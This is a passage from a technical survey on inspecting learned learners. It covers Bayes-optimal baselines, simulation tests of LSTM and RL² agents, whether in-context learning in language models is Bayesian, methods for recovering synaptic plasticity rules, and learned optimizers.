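A prior also limits how far experience can adapt a learner. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) trained networks on uniformly distributed coins and then tried to adapt them to this same pair of coins without changing their weights. No sequence of tosses can do this for an ideal learner, because beliefs that start from a uniform prior never have more than one peak, and the new task needs two. Even tuned input vectors that do not correspond to any real toss failed to produce optimal predictions, but retraining all the weights succeeded.

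### What an inspector gains, and what remains open

The theory is useful mainly because it provides a reference, the Bayesian predictor, that does not depend on the network. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) treats this predictor as a benchmark for testing a trained network instead of assuming that the network matches it. The comparison requires tasks simple enough to solve exactly, which is why Mikulik and colleagues chose such tasks for their experimental test of the theory.

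Some checks do not require knowing the prior. If the order of the tosses carries no information, reordering them should not change a Bayesian learner's prediction. Its current prediction should also equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by how likely it considers each result. For instance, if it gives heads a probability of 8/12 after seven heads in ten tosses, and would move to 9/13 after another head or 8/13 after a tail, the weighted average is (8/12)·(9/13) + (4/12)·(8/13) = 8/12. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) turned both conditions into statistical tests for transformers trained on bandits. The transformers failed the tests even when they performed almost as well as Thompson sampling.

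Researchers can also estimate the prior that a network has acquired. Aswadi and colleagues used a coin-predicting network to generate long sequences from an empty input and recorded the fraction of heads in each. The distribution of these fractions closely matched the uniform prior used in training. Starting the sequences from observed tosses gives an estimate of the network's posterior instead. The method assumes that each generated sequence behaves like repeated tosses of one coin, at least in the long run, which is hard to verify for a trained network.

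This theory does not determine the internal algorithm. For histories of up to ten tosses, a machine could reach the minimum loss by counting heads and tails, which takes 66 states, or by looking up the answer in a table of all 2,047 possible histories. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, propose comparing a network with several candidate algorithms on the histories where the candidates disagree most. They point out that this finds the closest candidate but "does not identify a unique internal algorithm".

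The argument also does little to constrain behavior after rare histories. The excess loss is a sum over histories, each weighted by its probability in training. If a history occurs once in a million lifetimes, an excess loss of 10 bits there adds only 0.00001 bits to the average. Histories that never occur in training add nothing, so the network may do anything after them. For an agent, these include every situation that its own policy would never lead to. If an inspector forces an optimal agent to make a move it would always avoid, the theory does not constrain what the agent does next. The argument also concerns only actions, so several different goals can fit it equally well.

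For large systems, there may be no known Bayesian predictor to compare against. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* shows that meta-learning can arise without anyone designing a set of tasks. If an agent with limited memory keeps returning to the same internal state, the stretches of data between visits act like separate training tasks. Ordinary training on one long stream can then produce a learning algorithm whose prior nobody has written down. Genewein and colleagues describe the most advanced language models as implicitly meta-trained on an unknown distribution. The theory gives a reason to expect such models to behave like Bayesian learners, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate which predictions they should make.

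## Experiments that compare trained learners with the known optimal solution

For some small tasks, researchers can calculate both the Bayes-optimal predictions and the state a learner needs to make them. They can then check whether a trained network's predictions match the optimal ones and whether it produces them in the same way as the optimal solution. Mikulik and colleagues made both comparisons for 14 tasks.

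### Fourteen tasks with a known optimum

In ten of the tasks, a network had to predict the next observation from a source with unknown parameters. Three of these used coins, three used a source with three possible symbols, and four used continuous quantities. Tasks of the same kind differed in their priors; one coin task, for example, mostly used coins that favoured tails. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits. Each lifetime lasted 20 steps, and Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights.

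The networks were LSTMs whose state had 64 numbers for the prediction tasks and 512 for the bandits, while the optimal learner needs only two to four numbers. In a prediction task, the optimal learner follows a short update rule, such as adding one to the count of heads. In a bandit, it uses the Gittins index, which scores each arm separately and so avoids working backwards through every possible future.

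To compare predictions, the researchers gave both learners the same observations and added up the KL divergence between their predictions over each lifetime. For bandits, they compared rewards instead, because several policies can be equally good. This comparison misses differences in choices that don't affect the average reward. Over 500 lifetimes per task, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimum. They also stayed close to it when lifetimes were extended from the 20 steps used in training to 30.

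### When one machine simulates another

To compare how the two learners work inside, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. A machine M simulates a machine N if there is a map φ from N's states to M's states that meets two conditions:

- if an input takes N from state s to state s′, the same input takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′);
- N in state s and M in state φ(s) give the same output for every input.

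Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other, but simulation can also hold in only one direction. A machine that counts heads and tails simulates one that stores the whole sequence of tosses. The map φ counts the stored tosses, so it sends both heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads to (2, 1). The storing machine does not simulate the counting machine, because φ would have to send (2, 1) to both sequences, and a map gives only one result for each input.

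A trained network's states are lists of continuous numbers, so the researchers tested for approximate simulation:

1. They ran the network and the optimal learner on the same inputs and recorded both states at every step. For bandits, the inputs came from the trained network's own play.
2. They reduced the network's state to its main directions of variation, keeping as many as the optimal learner has numbers.
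3. They trained a small separate network to serve as φ, using 500 lifetimes.
4. On 500 new lifetimes, they measured two errors. The state dissimilarity is the mean squared difference between the mapped states and the real ones. The output dissimilarity compares the first machine's output with what the second machine does when placed in the mapped state.

Both errors were low when φ mapped the network's states to the optimal learner's, so the optimal learner simulates the network well. When φ mapped the optimal learner's states to the network's, the output dissimilarity was often too large to ignore.

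A network trained only to predict need not merge the states it reaches after sequences such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that theirs did not. Mapping both states to (2, 1) loses no information that matters for prediction. But φ maps (2, 1) back to a single network state, and training it on squared error pulls its output towards the average of the network's two states. The network may never enter that average state in normal use, and its prediction from there may be wrong.

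The procedure may add to the mismatch. To place the network in a mapped state, the researchers set only the main directions of variation and left the others at their average values. These other directions accounted for 3 to 12 per cent of the variation in the trained networks, and some of that variation may affect the output.

An inspector wants to translate a network's state into counts, so the direction that works is the more useful one. The translation discards whatever else the state contains, such as the order of the tosses. Losing that information made almost no difference to the output on the tested histories, but it could matter on unfamiliar ones.

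### Why untrained networks also score well

State dissimilarity on its own is weak evidence, because untrained networks with random weights often scored about as well on it as trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights tends to map every history to a different state, so a flexible φ can learn to compute the number of heads from that state. A good score therefore doesn't show that the network itself counted them.

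There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses but only 21 possible counts of heads. A network that has a different state for every sequence has not summarised anything, even though anyone can compute the counts from its state. The output test detects this problem in an untrained network, because the network's predictions are very different from the optimal ones. Successful decoding with any probe shows only that the information is present.

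### Harder tasks and a memory trained to predict

Kuo and colleagues ran the simulation test on a wider range of tasks. In the Tiger task, an agent has to choose between a door with a treasure (a reward of 10) and a door with a tiger (a penalty of 100). It can first listen for the tiger, for a penalty of 1, but what it hears is right only 70 or 80 per cent of the time. In a harder version, the tiger also has a 10 per cent chance of switching doors at each step.

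Another task, the oracle bandit, has eleven arms and six pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the winner. An agent that pulls the eleventh arm first and then the winning arm five times collects 25.55 on average, before discounting. An agent that tries the first ten arms one by one until it finds the winner, and then keeps pulling it, averages 14.4.

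The researchers compared standard RL² agents with agents whose memory learns by predicting the next observation and reward. Both kinds of agent had a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a narrow "bottleneck" layer of 4 to 16 numbers and then a policy. In the RL² agents, reward trained all three parts. In the predictive agents, the prediction task trained the recurrent layer and the bottleneck, and reward trained only the policy.

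The table gives the state dissimilarity, in hundredths, when φ maps the optimal beliefs to the agent's states, the direction in which Mikulik and colleagues' networks matched less well. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Task | RL², bottleneck | Predictive agent, bottleneck | RL², recurrent layer | Predictive agent, recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.38 | 0.81 | 11.43 | 21.37 |
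| Bandit with changing payout rates | 2.38 | 1.09 | 10.26 | 4.86 |
| Moving tiger, 70 per cent accuracy | 7.10 | 2.30 | 35.44 | 20.65 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.29 | 2.33 | 53.72 | 39.33 |
| Cart with a hidden goal | 30.51 | 13.16 | 36.02 | 32.78 |

The predictive agents' bottlenecks matched the optimal beliefs more closely than the RL² agents' did in every task. In most tasks both types of agent earned close to the optimal reward, so behaviour alone would not have revealed the difference. The exceptions were the oracle bandit and the hardest version of the Tiger task, where only the predictive agents got close. On the oracle bandit, the RL² agents learned to pull the eleventh arm first, but they didn't use its hint consistently.

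The recurrent layers still matched poorly, and on the ordinary bandit the predictive agents' recurrent layer was further from the optimal beliefs than that of RL². This limits what an inspector can learn from the bottleneck. The bottleneck holds everything the policy uses at the current step, but the recurrent layer is what carries information forward, and it may contain things that only affect later choices. (Squared errors also depend on how large a layer's activations are, so comparisons between layers are rough.)

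Kuo and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered. Training the memory partly on reward did not improve the match. Removing a penalty that discourages large changes in belief made little difference in some tasks, but on the oracle bandit it raised the error in mapping the bottleneck to the optimal beliefs from 0.08 to 24.4 hundredths. Prediction therefore seems to account for most, but not all, of the improvement. The method helps people design a new learner whose beliefs they can read, but it does not make an existing RL² agent easier to read.

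### When the best policy is not to learn

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler studied a bandit in which one arm always pays 0. For each lifetime, they drew the other arm's average payout, μ, from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ. Individual payouts also varied around μ. Suppose that an agent with a lifetime of T pulls tries the uncertain arm n times and then sticks with whichever arm looks better. Its expected total is

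−n + (T − n)·E[μ if the agent's estimate of μ is positive, and 0 otherwise].

If payouts do not vary around μ, a single pull reveals μ. With σ = 1, the expectation in the formula is then about 0.083. In a lifetime of 10 pulls, trying the arm once gives −1 + 9 × 0.083 ≈ −0.25, so the agent should never try it. In a lifetime of 100 pulls, trying it once gives about 7.2, so the agent should try it. With σ = 0.5, the uncertain arm is so rarely the better one that the expectation falls to 0.0042, and the agent should not try that arm even in a lifetime of 100 pulls.

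RL² agents that learned also had different hidden dynamics from those that made a fixed choice. Lange and Sprekeler plotted the hidden states of one network of each kind. The state of the network that learned settled into one of two regions, depending on which arm was better, while the state of the fixed-choice network settled into the same region either way. An inspector could use this difference to tell whether a network learns at all, but two networks are weak evidence that it holds generally.

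The researchers also trained 1,000 networks under conditions where learning was only slightly better than a fixed choice. Some never tried the uncertain arm, while others explored and learned. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, so an inspector could not have predicted from a full description of the training which kind a particular network was. Under conditions further from the point where learning and a fixed choice do equally well, all 1,000 networks adopted similar policies.

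The reference solution is slightly short of optimal because it fixes the number of trial pulls in advance, whereas an ideal agent could stop early after a few very bad payouts. This difference could shift the exact boundary between the two kinds of policy, but it doesn't affect the basic trade-off.

### Coins that change without warning

In the prediction tasks described so far, the source stayed the same for a whole lifetime. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 tosses in which a new coin could replace the old one at hidden moments. Their prior made strongly biased coins more likely. Under this prior, if the coin never changes, the probability that the next toss is heads is (heads + ½)/(tosses + 1), which is 0.95 after 100 heads and then 5 tails. If the coin changed just before the tails, only the last five tosses count, and the probability is 0.08. An optimal predictor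 has to weigh both possibilities, along with every other set of points at which the coin could have changed.

There are 2²⁵⁵ ways to divide 256 tosses into consecutive segments, but efficient algorithms can compute the exact answer for certain priors over when the coin changes. Genewein and colleagues used two such algorithms as references. They trained ten networks of each of several types, including LSTMs and transformers. The best network of each type came close to the relevant optimum, except that simple recurrent networks did slightly worse on one of the priors. When the coin changed at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and predicted as well as an algorithm that was given the time of each change.

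The networks also shared the weaknesses of the optimal algorithms. When the changes followed a different pattern from the one in training, networks trained on one of the priors lost about as much accuracy as the exact algorithm for that prior. For the other prior, the networks that had matched the algorithm best tended to do worst on the new pattern. All the networks became less accurate on sequences longer than 256 tosses, though LSTMs declined less than transformers. The study compared only predictions, so it doesn't show whether the networks track possible moments of change as the exact algorithms do.

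### Is in-context learning in language models Bayesian?

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. These models have no exact optimum without a known prior, so researchers have tested whether the models have general properties of Bayesian learners, or compared them with a Bayesian learner that has a simple prior.

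Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, took the first approach and tested the averaging condition described earlier, known as the martingale property. They gave each model 50 tosses of a coin and had it continue the sequence, feeding its own output back in. Since the tosses it generates contain no new information, its predictions should not drift on average as the sequence grows.

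Most of the models passed on continuations of 25 tosses, though GPT-4 failed on two of the three coins. The models failed more often with 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 failed clearly on numbers drawn from a normal distribution, even on short continuations. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than those on short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of error at each step adds up. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each toss, it will do so at some point in 22 per cent of 25-toss continuations and 63 per cent of 100-toss ones.

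A reply came from Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that models change their predictions when someone reorders the examples, which an exact Bayesian learner for such data would never do. But they ask how much accuracy this costs. After 256 coin tosses, the predictions of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters cost only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per toss more than those of a Bayesian learner. (These scores mix a 1 per cent share of random guessing into the models' predictions, to avoid extreme values.)

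After so many tosses, almost any sensible method gives nearly the same answer, including simply predicting the observed share of heads. The comparison after four tosses is more informative. The smaller model's predictions, averaged over different orderings, were 0.011 bits from the Bayesian ones and about 0.145 bits from the observed share. In other tasks, however, order sensitivity can noticeably increase a model's loss. When Chlon and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from a set of text passages, averaging over different passage orders reduced its loss by 0.10 nats per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was only 0.01.

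They also probed Qwen2.5-7B's activations and recovered the number of heads and the number of tosses almost perfectly, but because of the reservoir effect, this does not show that the model uses these counts. To test whether it does, they copied a small part of the activations from a run with one set of counts into a run with another. This moved the model's preference between the two answers about 88 per cent of the way to its value in the run they copied from, while copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore uses the counts to make its predictions.

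Studies that compare models with a simple Bayesian reference disagree about where the errors come from. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly follow Bayesian updates on biased coins and that their errors come mostly from poor priors. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 tosses, one per turn of a conversation. Predictions from the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while those from the larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

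An ordinary prior should matter little after 100 tosses, so these results seem to count against Gupta and colleagues' explanation, but an unusual prior could produce the same overshoot. For example, the network described earlier that trained only on coins with a 20 or 80 per cent chance of heads would give predictions that are too extreme on a 75 per cent coin, even while applying Bayes' rule perfectly. Because the martingale test holds for any prior over such coins, it can distinguish a faulty update from an unexpected prior, which a comparison with a single reference cannot do.

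Samanta and colleagues also found a gap between what models infer and what they do with it. In one task, a model saw a user's ratings of up to 50 films and had to work out which of four types of user this was, then predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions did not reliably improve. Reading a model's belief correctly may therefore not be enough to predict its next answer. (All of these tests used models well behind today's leading ones, so the results may not carry over.)

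### How far a known optimum can take an inspector

For tasks with a computable optimum, researchers could test trained networks more thoroughly than they have so far. An inspector could run a coin-predicting network on all 1,048,576 sequences of 20 tosses and find its largest error, which would verify its behaviour for lifetimes of that length. A two-armed bandit with 20 pulls has about a million times as many histories, so an inspector would probably have to sample them. Mikulik and colleagues took their bandit histories from the trained network's play, and Kuo and colleagues took theirs from the optimal agent's, so neither set covers situations that both agents avoid.

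Mikulik and colleagues note that simulation testing does not strictly need a computable optimum, because it can compare any two learners. An inspector could use it to check whether a new network works like one that people have already studied. The main difficulty would be finding histories that cover enough of what the learners might experience.

Even a perfect match in beliefs is weak evidence about goals. An agent whose goal was to lose at the bandit would need the same four counts as one whose goal was to win, and could have the same state dissimilarity. Only its choices would differ. Researchers also have to specify a goal, in the form of a reward, before they can compute the optimal policy, so the comparison tests whether a network acts like a learner with that particular goal. An inspector could compare the network with optimal policies for several possible goals, but this can identify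 the network's goal only if it is among those tested.

In a maze experiment by Lange and Sprekeler, a small reward stayed in a fixed place while the locations of larger rewards changed between lifetimes. Agents trained on short lifetimes learned to walk to the small reward repeatedly, while agents trained on longer ones explored and found the larger rewards. When the researchers gave the first group 100 steps, enough time for exploring to yield more reward, those agents still went to the small one. They might have acquired a habit of going there, or they might have been trying to maximize reward as if their lifetimes were still short.

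## Recovering known learning rules: studies of synaptic plasticity

Researchers can test a method for identifying learning rules on a case where they already know the rule. They use the known rule to generate activity or behaviour, give the method only this data, and check whether it recovers the same rule. They can also choose a task for which a good rule is already known and, without using any information about that rule, search for any rule that does the task well.

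Most of this work comes from neuroscience. Nobody can track the strengths of large numbers of synapses (the connections between neurons) in a living animal while it learns, so neuroscientists try to infer the brain's plasticity rules from what they can observe. An inspector who sees only the behaviour or activity of an artificial network has the same problem.

### Hebb's rule and Oja's rule

Hebb's rule is the basic Hebbian write already described for fast weights:

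Δw = η·x·y,

where x is the activity before the connection, y is the activity after it and η is a learning rate. On its own the rule is unstable, because stronger weights produce a larger output, which makes the next increase larger still. Oja's rule, from 1982, adds a term that shrinks the weights when the output is large:

Δw = η·(x·y − y²·w).

Suppose that a neuron has inputs x = (2, 1) and weights w = (0.6, 0.8), and that η = 0.1. Its output is the weighted sum of its inputs, y = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

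- Hebb's rule changes the weights by 0.1 × 2 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2), which gives (1, 1). The length of the weight vector rises from 1 to about 1.41.
- Oja's rule also subtracts 0.1 × 2² × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32). The total change is (0.16, −0.12), which gives (0.76, 0.68), with a length of about 1.02.

Both rules turn the weights towards the input, but Oja's rule also keeps the length of the weight vector close to 1. Over many inputs that average zero, its weights settle on the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most.

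### Finding a rule from what it achieves

In *A meta-learning approach to (re)discover plasticity rules that carve a desired function*, Confavreux, Zenke and colleagues (2020) used this property as the target of a search. Each candidate rule was a weighted sum of the 27 terms xᵃ·yᵇ·wᶜ in which every exponent is 0, 1 or 2. Oja's rule has a coefficient of 1 for x·y, −1 for y²·w and 0 for the other 25 terms.

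The search started from random coefficients. For each candidate rule, the researchers trained a single neuron, usually on 20 datasets, and measured how far its final weights were from the first principal component. An evolutionary algorithm then generated new candidates near those that had done best. The search recovered Oja's rule for neurons with up to 100 inputs, the most that the researchers could test in reasonable time.

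Confavreux and colleagues also searched for two rules at once, in networks with up to 50 inputs and 5 outputs that had to find the first five principal components. The known solution uses Oja's rule for the connections from the inputs and an anti-Hebbian rule, which is Hebb's rule with a minus sign, for the connections between the outputs. The search recovered both rules with coefficients in the right proportions but not the right overall size. They suggest that a penalty on large coefficients caused this. The task also does little to determine the size, at least for Oja's rule, because doubling both of its coefficients speeds up learning without changing the final weights.

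A search can also build its own terms. Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving to learn*, used genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates short formulas and keeps the best ones. In one of their tasks, a "student" neuron had to match the voltage of a "teacher" neuron that received the same input. The known rule for this task is a form of gradient descent,

Δw = η·(v − u)·s,

where v is the teacher's voltage, u is the student's and s is a smoothed record of the input spikes. About half of the runs found rules that performed about as well as this one, and two found exactly this formula. One of the other successful rules was

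Δw = η·(v − u)·s·(2u − 1)/v.

When u and v are large and close together, the last factor is nearly 2 (about 1.86 at u = 20 and v = 21), so this is the known rule with a higher learning rate. The two rules would behave very differently elsewhere. If v were positive and u below 0.5, the factor would be negative and the student would move away from the teacher. Because the formula is short, a reader can work out where it matches gradient descent and where it doesn't.

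*Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum, 2023) studies a task for which researchers know several useful ingredients but not how to combine them. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, sends errors backwards through connections that mirror the forward ones, and the brain is not known to have such connections. Feedback alignment uses fixed random connections instead, but it learns slowly in deep networks. In each round of the search for a learning rule, a new five-layer network with random weights learned to sort handwritten characters into five classes from 250 images, which it saw one at a time. Feedback alignment reached about 25 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing and about 70 per cent for backpropagation.

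The researchers then let the search combine ten candidate terms, with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients to push unhelpful terms towards zero. Accuracy approached that of backpropagation after about 300 rounds. By about 600 rounds, all but three of the coefficients had shrunk towards zero. The remaining rule for each connection was

Δw = −a·e·x − b·e·d + c·(a version of Oja's rule),

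where e is the error at the receiving neuron, d is the error at the sending neuron, and a, b and c are the learned coefficients. The first term is ordinary feedback alignment.

Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum had no known rule to compare this result with, so they tested what each added term did. The e·d term brought the errors sent through the random connections closer to those of backpropagation. In a three-layer network, it reduced the angle between them at one layer from 82 to 28 degrees. The Oja term barely changed these angles but still improved accuracy, apparently by helping the earlier layers extract more distinct features.

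These tests show that the surviving terms help, but they don't show that the others are useless, since a term may drop out because it duplicates one that stays. The results also depend on which candidate terms were included. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum, for example, left out Hebb's rule itself because it made the network's activity grow out of control.

### Inferring a rule from observations

In all of these searches, people specified what the learner should achieve. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar system may not know what it was meant to achieve, and may have only a record of its activity or behaviour.

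Choosing among a few known rules is easier than recovering a formula. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 networks on image and sound tasks, each with one of four rules: gradient descent with momentum, Adam (another common optimizer), feedback alignment, or information alignment, which also adjusts the backward connections. They recorded statistics throughout training, such as the mean and variance of each layer's weights and activations, and trained classifiers to identify the rule from them.

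The best classifier hardly ever confused the rules, whereas guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. It did almost as well on network architectures that were absent from its training data, but worse on some unfamiliar tasks. Momentum and information alignment were easy to tell apart even though they led to similar accuracy on a standard image task, so a record of learning can reveal differences that final performance does not. Statistics of activations were more reliable than statistics of weights when the measurements were noisy or covered only some of the units.

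However, the classifier can only output one of the four names, even if a network uses some other rule. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022) also choose between known types in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, using changes in the flow of neural activity to distinguish supervised learning from reinforcement learning.

Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, tried to recover the formula itself. They gave a model network the same inputs as the system they were studying, and adjusted the coefficients of the model's plasticity rule until its activity or choices matched those recorded. To test the method, they simulated a network that learned by Oja's rule and fitted the same 27 terms that Confavreux and colleagues had used. From the activity alone, the coefficients of the two terms in Oja's rule approached their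 correct values of 1 and −1, and the others approached zero. The method still worked well with recordings from only half of the neurons, but it did not find the right coefficients when the recordings were both very noisy and very incomplete.

Recovering a rule from behaviour is harder. Mehta and colleagues simulated an animal that accepted or rejected each of 240 stimuli in sequence, and fitted rules to its choices. The table shows the results for five planted rules, in which r is a reward signal. An R² of 1 means that the fitted model reproduced the true weights or activity perfectly. The last column shows the percentage of deviance explained, which measures how well the model predicted the choices.

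| Planted rule for Δw | Weights, R² | Activity, R² | Choices, deviance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| x·r | 0.78 | 0.94 | 62% |
| x·r² − 0.05·y | 0.96 | 0.97 | 34% |
| x·r − 0.05·w | 0.70 | 0.86 | 52% |
| x·r² − 0.05·x·w·r | 0.78 | 0.92 | 51% |
| x·y·w·r − 0.05·r | 0.41 | 0.51 | 84% |

The model predicted choices best in the case where it matched the weights and activity worst. A good fit to behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the inferred rule is right. More data didn't solve this problem. For the rule x·r, extending the record from 240 to 1,920 choices raised the deviance explained from 62 to 80 per cent, but the R² for the weights fell from 0.78 to 0.64. (These are averages of only three runs, so small differences may be noise.)

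Mehta and colleagues then applied the method to 18 real fruit flies, whose true learning rule nobody knows. The flies chose repeatedly between two odours that brought rewards with different probabilities. The model predicted their choices better when the change in each synapse could depend on that synapse's current strength. The coefficient for this dependence was negative, which suggests that the synapses gradually weaken. This agrees with earlier evidence that flies forget such associations, and with how long they take to forget them. There was weaker evidence (p = 0.067) that the flies' learning also depends on how a reward compares with the recent average reward.

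The fly results are stronger evidence for forgetting than for any exact formula. As with the two copies of the bandit network, even an exact formula would not show which option a particular fly had come to prefer.

### Different rules with the same result

A search may also fail to find a unique rule because several rules do the same job. Confavreux and colleagues found this when they simulated a spiking neuron with 1,000 inputs that had to learn to fire five times per second. Only the weights of its 200 inhibitory inputs, which suppress firing, could change, and the rule for changing them had six parameters. On average, the neuron settles at a firing rate of

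−α·p/(β + h·p),

where p is the firing rate of the inhibitory inputs, α is the weight change after each input spike, β is the change after each output spike, and h combines the four parameters that govern the response to pairs of spikes. At p = 10, very different rules give the same result:

- α = −1, β = 2 and h = 0 give 10/2 = 5 spikes per second;
- α = −1, β = 0 and h = 0.2 give 10/(0.2 × 10) = 5 spikes per second.

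If the input rate doubled to 20, the neuron would settle at 10 spikes per second under the rule with β = 2 but stay at 5 under the rule with h = 0.2. Someone who had only observed the neuron at p = 10 could not tell which rule it used.

The details of a search can determine which of several equivalent rules it returns. A hand-designed rule for this task relied on pairs of spikes, but the search favoured rules in which the α and β terms accounted for most of the weight change. These rules reached the target rate quickly, and each candidate had only one simulated minute to reach it.

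Rules that perform about equally well can even change a connection in opposite directions. In another of Jordan and colleagues' tasks, a neuron had to detect a repeating pattern among random spikes. The rule could depend on the order of the spikes at the two ends of a connection and on E, which is 1 when the spikes coincide and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. If the output neuron fires just before the input neuron, one of the evolved rules changes the connection by η·(1 − w)·E and another changes it by −η·E/w. At w = 0.5 and E = 0.8, these changes are +0.4η and −1.6η. Both rules also include changes after each individual spike, which bring the totals to +0.4η and −2.1η. The two rules detected the pattern about equally well, so measuring a single connection would reveal the difference between them, but measuring only the neuron's performance would not.

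The same problem arises in larger networks. Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, trained recurrent networks of about 5,000 spiking neurons to respond more strongly to a familiar stimulus than to a new one. Because their search for a rule involves chance, running it twice from the same starting point produced two dissimilar rules, both of which solved the task. Some relationships between the parameters were the same in both runs. For example, candidate rules with a higher α tended to have a lower β. An inspector could probably trust a relationship that recurs across searches more than the exact formula from any one of them.

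More flexible rules made the results harder to trust. When the researchers allowed 21 parameters for each type of connection instead of six, the search still found rules that solved the familiarity task, but most neurons were either silent or fired at unrealistic rates. On a simpler task, in which the network had to keep its activity steady, the more complex rules also worked less well in runs longer than those used in the search. The researchers scored only task performance, which left the rest of the network's behaviour unconstrained.

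In *Memory by a thousand rules* (2025), Confavreux and others used automated searches to collect thousands of sets of four plasticity rules, one for each combination of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. They selected the sets only for keeping a network's activity stable, but simple forms of memory, such as detecting new stimuli, appeared almost unavoidably. An inspector who knew only the selection criterion would have missed an ability that most of these learners had. Most of the rules were unstable on their own, so studying them one at a time would have been misleading.

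*Discovering heterogeneous synaptic plasticity rules via large-scale neural evolution* (2026) extends the search to rules with more than 2,600 adjustable parameters each and again finds families of rules with very different formulas but similar behaviour.

### When a planted test justifies trust

Recovering a planted rule shows that a method can work under the conditions of the test. Whether it can also recover an unknown rule depends on how similar those conditions are to the new ones.

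The method requires a search space that contains the true rule or something close to it. Oja's rule needs only two of the 27 terms that the searches allowed, and the five rules in the table can be written in the terms that Mehta and colleagues used. Real synapses may follow rules that depend on their longer history, which the method leaves out. The method would then return the best substitute it could find, which might fit well enough to seem correct. Researchers could measure this risk by simulating synapses that follow rules the search cannot express and checking whether the fit is noticeably worse.

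The model network also has to resemble the real one. In their tests with planted rules, Mehta and colleagues gave the fitted model the same architecture as the network that produced the data. They warn that errors in a map of an animal's neural wiring could cause the method to infer the wrong rule.

The data must also distinguish between the candidate rules. As Mehta and colleagues point out, x and x² are indistinguishable if x is always 0 or 1. They suspect that the fitted rule would be unique with infinite data, but that depends on which values of x the data include. A single trial with x = 2 could separate x from x², when any number of zeros and ones would not. A poorly designed task can cause a similar problem. Jordan and colleagues note that if the neurons carrying their repeating pattern had fired at a different average rate from the background, the search could have found rules that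 used this difference and ignored the pattern.

Researchers inspecting artificial learners have an advantage here because they can usually choose the inputs. In a system such as AutoHebb, they can set the activity at both ends of a connection, run one update and read the change in its fast weight. If they can't see inside the system, they can simulate several rival rules with realistic noise and amounts of data, and check which ones their method fails to distinguish. They can then look for an input that would produce different results under the remaining candidates. For the spiking neuron, they would double the rate of the inhibitory inputs and check whether the neuron's own firing rate also doubles.

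## Analysing learned optimizers as dynamical systems

An inspector can put a learned optimizer in any state, give it any gradient and record the step it takes. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) used this access to work out how several learned optimizers operate. They treated each one as a dynamical system, meaning a state that a fixed rule updates at each step, and studied where that state settles and how it gets there.

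Their optimizers have the form

h′ = F(h, g), x′ = x + w·h′,

where x is a parameter of the network or function being optimized, g is its gradient, h is the optimizer's state, and the readout weights w turn the new state into a step. The outer loop trains F, w and the initial state.

### Four tasks and three baselines

Each optimizer was a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, with 256 units. (Versions with 64 and 128 units behaved similarly.) A separate copy ran on every parameter and received only that parameter's gradient. It did not receive the loss, the parameter's value or the number of steps so far. The researchers trained a different optimizer for each kind of problem:

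- linear regression, which means minimising ½‖Ax − b‖² for randomly drawn A and b;
- the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², a standard test in which a curved valley leads to a single minimum at (1, 1);
- the two-moons dataset, where a network with three hidden layers of 64 units learns to separate two interlocking crescents of points;
- MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that a network learns to recognise, which the 2021 revision of the paper added.

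They compared the learned optimizers with three hand-designed ones. Momentum keeps a velocity v, which accumulates past gradients, and steps along it:

v′ = 0.9·v + g, Δx = −η·v′.

RMSProp keeps a running average s of the squared gradient and divides by its square root, Δx = −η·g/√s, so parameters with large gradients get a lower learning rate. Adam combines this scaling with a running average of the gradient itself. With the common settings that *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) lists, it averages the gradient over about ten steps and the squared gradient over about a thousand.

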